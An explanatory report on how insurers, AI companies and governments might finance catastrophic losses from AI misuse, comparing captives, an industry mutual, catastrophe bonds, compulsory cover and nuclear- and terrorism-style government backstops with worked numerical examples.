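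A wave of attacks would probably cost insurers more per victim than an outage. Cyber policies clearly cover malicious break-ins, and each victim of an attack has to rebuild its own machines, whereas one repair at Microsoft ended the outage for everyone. If 500 firms like the parts maker each claimed their full $3 million limit, insurers would owe $1.5 billion, the top of the range for CrowdStrike. Full claims from about 5,500 such firms would exceed the world's yearly cyber premiums. To cause losses that large, attackers would have to seriously damage thousands of insured firms within a year. In the large campaigns documented so far, they mostly stole data, which causes smaller losses than stopping a factory.

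Insurers also have to survive a cyber catastrophe alongside other disasters. In May 2026 the Bank of England gave insurers three weeks of simulated news about a hurricane, an earthquake, a windstorm, a market downturn and a supply-chain cyberattack that stopped manufacturers (Lister, 2026, *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise*). The 25 major insurers in the test kept the capital they needed, but they relied heavily on reinsurance and on support from their parent groups (Business Quarter, 2026, *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies*). That result is less reassuring if reinsurers also suffer heavy losses in the same year. The regulator also found weaknesses in the insurers' cyber data (Hughes, 2026, *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps*).

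### Cover on sale and cover that AI companies want

An AI company pays for a victim's losses only if it is liable, but its liability could also accumulate, since one weak filter might lead to thousands of claims. Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in the same article that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells that much. Insurers that specialise in AI put the companies' potential legal liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though these insurers benefit from high estimates.

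A company that wants more cover than one insurer will sell can buy it in layers from several. If each layer is $50 million, the first insurer pays losses up to $50 million, the second pays the next $50 million, and so on. Cover of $2 billion would then take 40 insurers, all willing to take the same risk. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total.

That may be enough for ordinary misuse. The invented attacker's 12 victims lost $15 million in total, so $300 million would pay for 20 such campaigns even if the AI company owed the whole loss every time. The company could pay for more out of its own money, as Anthropic did when it agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The shortage matters for rare disasters. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues consider one with about $100 billion in direct damage, which could cost several trillion dollars of economic output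 if insurers responded by withdrawing cover.

They think AI cover with limits in the billions is possible by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on incident data, safety standards and catastrophe models. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, are more cautious about losses that spread from one model to many policyholders. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affects many customers at once.

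### Captives and self-insurance

An AI company can keep the risk and pay losses from its own funds. It can also set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The company pays the captive a premium each year, and the captive builds up reserves and can buy reinsurance directly. If the company pays in $100 million a year, the captive will have $500 million after five years, plus any interest.

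Insuring through a captive, an insurer the company itself owns, encourages care because the company loses its own money when something goes wrong. It also avoids arguments with an outside insurer over exclusions. But it doesn't spread the risk. If a $2 billion loss comes in the second year, when the captive has $200 million, the company has to find the other $1.8 billion.

A company's incentive to prevent harm also weakens once a loss could exceed everything the company has. Suppose a company worth $40 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $40 billion, so its own expected loss is $400 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend $600 million a year to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $1 billion a year in expected harm.

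Trout would therefore not let AI companies use a pure captive, which insures only its owner, to meet an insurance requirement. With a captive, there is also no outsider who can refuse cover when the company's safeguards are poor.

### An industry mutual

A mutual is an insurer that its policyholders own. Trout wants the few major AI developers to share one that covers the catastrophes other insurers usually exclude. American nuclear plants already insure against damage to their own property through a mutual that electricity companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

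Suppose five AI companies each have a 2% chance a year of owing $5 billion, and their risks are independent. The expected total is $500 million a year, so each member pays in $100 million a year. But there is a 40% chance of at least one such loss within five years, and by then the mutual will have collected at most $2.5 billion. So the members must also promise to pay more after a disaster. If one strikes in the first year, the mutual has $500 million and each member owes another $900 million.

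That is much easier to survive than $5 billion, and it gives each member a strong reason to watch the others. AI companies understand each other's safeguards better than ordinary insurers do. A disaster at one company would also bring bad publicity, and perhaps new laws, for all of them.

However, five members are few to share large losses, and their risks are not really independent. If one trick gets past three companies' filters, the mutual could face three large losses in a year. Members are also competitors, and a careful company may not want to pay for a reckless rival's losses. Incumbents could use the mutual's safety conditions to keep newcomers out, which would concern competition authorities. Developers of open-weight models in other countries could decline to join.

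### Catastrophe bonds

Investors can carry some of the risk too. An insurer sets up a special company that sells, say, $100 million of bonds and puts the money in safe assets. The investors earn the interest on those assets plus an extra payment from the insurer. If a specified catastrophe happens, the insurer gets the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back after a few years.

If the extra payment is 9% a year and the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the insurer pays $9 million a year for $100 million of cover with an expected payout of $2 million. This is expensive, but the money is already in an account, so the insurer needn't worry about whether a reinsurer can pay after a global disaster.

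Existing cyber bonds start to pay only after very large losses. In July 2024, the trade publication Artemis didn't expect the CrowdStrike outage to affect any of them, even if the industry's losses approached $1.5 billion.

The hard part is writing the trigger. A bond that pays after "a catastrophe caused by AI misuse" would need proof of AI's role in thousands of attacks. A bond that pays when the whole industry's cyber losses exceed $5 billion in a year avoids the need for that proof, but an insurer could then have large losses and no payout in a year when the industry's total stays below $5 billion. The 12 break-ins at one insurer's customers, for example, wouldn't come close to triggering it.

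Bonds also suit the victims' insurers better than the AI company's insurers. Cyber claims mostly settle within a year or two, while lawsuits against an AI company could still be running when investors expect their money back. Investors like bonds that cover hurricanes because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, but an AI catastrophe could easily lower the price of AI companies' shares, which many of the same investors own.

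### Compulsory cover

A legislature can require AI companies to have insurance, as Massachusetts did with drivers in 1927. Every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Compulsory cover ensures there is money for victims and stops careless companies from saving money by going without.

Trout favours requiring a few major developers to buy insurance with high limits that covers only catastrophic risks. He thinks a broad requirement with low limits would be worse. Having to buy $50 million of cover would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, and its insurer would have little reason to examine how the company guards against disaster.

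But a law can't make insurers sell what they consider too risky. If Congress required $5 billion of cover, AI companies probably couldn't buy it, and the law would in effect prohibit frontier models until a mutual or the government filled the gap. Insurers would also gain much power over the industry. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to unload at nearly all major oil ports. In 2012 the United States and its allies used this requirement to cut Iran's oil exports by denying insurance to ships that carried its oil.

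An insurance requirement would also fail to cover much of the misuse it was meant to pay for. A developer abroad could release an open-weight model without insurance, and criminals would have a reason to use it. Victims would still have to show that an insured company was legally responsible.

### Government backstops

Some people in the industry want the US government to pay for the largest AI losses. The two usual precedents, which work quite differently, are the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for nuclear accidents, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002.

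#### The nuclear model

Artzt and deVadoss explain that in the 1950s, no insurer would cover unlimited liability for a nuclear accident. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, roughly $16 billion is available. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

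CSIS proposes a similar arrangement for catastrophic AI losses that hit many policyholders together. It wants Congress to prepare the layers in advance but phase them in. Company contributions would be a problem because there are far fewer frontier AI companies than reactors. Five companies would each have to promise more than $3 billion to match the nuclear pool.

Price-Anderson also makes claims easier for victims, since operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe accident. A similar rule would let the parts maker claim without proving that the AI company was careless. Trout also thinks insurers improve safety most when the law makes one party liable regardless of fault. But while investigators know which reactor leaked, a wave of attacks might involve several companies' models and an open-weight one, and somebody would have to decide who was liable.

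The cap is controversial because it is a subsidy. If harm reached $100 billion, the companies would pay $16 billion and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $84 billion. Companies that could pay more would therefore have less reason to prevent the worst outcomes than they would without the law.

#### The terrorism model

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues. A 2002 law requires insurers to offer the cover. An insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. If the industry's losses exceed $200 million, the government then pays 80% of the rest, up to a yearly total of $100 billion for the programme.

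This would make the bad year survivable for the insurer in the invented portfolio. The insurer collects $30 million in premiums and owes $131 million in claims. It pays the first $6 million and a fifth of the remaining $125 million, for a total of $31 million, and the government pays the other $100 million. The insurer would pay out about one year's premiums instead of more than four.

The present law wouldn't cover most misuse, because it pays only if the Treasury certifies that the attacker was trying to coerce the public or influence the government. The parts maker's attacker only wanted money. A new law could use the size of the industry's losses as the trigger instead, but it would also pay for disasters unrelated to AI.

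Any backstop weakens the incentive to be careful. When people take less care because they expect the government to rescue them, economists call it charity hazard, and Trout lists it among the reasons that companies take too little care. An insurer that bears only a fifth of its largest losses has less reason to scan its customers' networks or to ask how quickly an AI company closes abusive accounts. But waiting until after a disaster to create a backstop can leave a long gap, as it did when Congress took 14 months to pass the terrorism law.

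The government could charge in advance for its promise, which the terrorism programme doesn't do. In the hypothetical portfolio, it would pay $100 million in one year out of 20, so a fair charge would be $5 million a year, a sixth of the insurer's premiums. To set the charge, the government would have to estimate how often bad years happen, which private insurers find hard to do. If its estimate is too low, taxpayers make up the difference.
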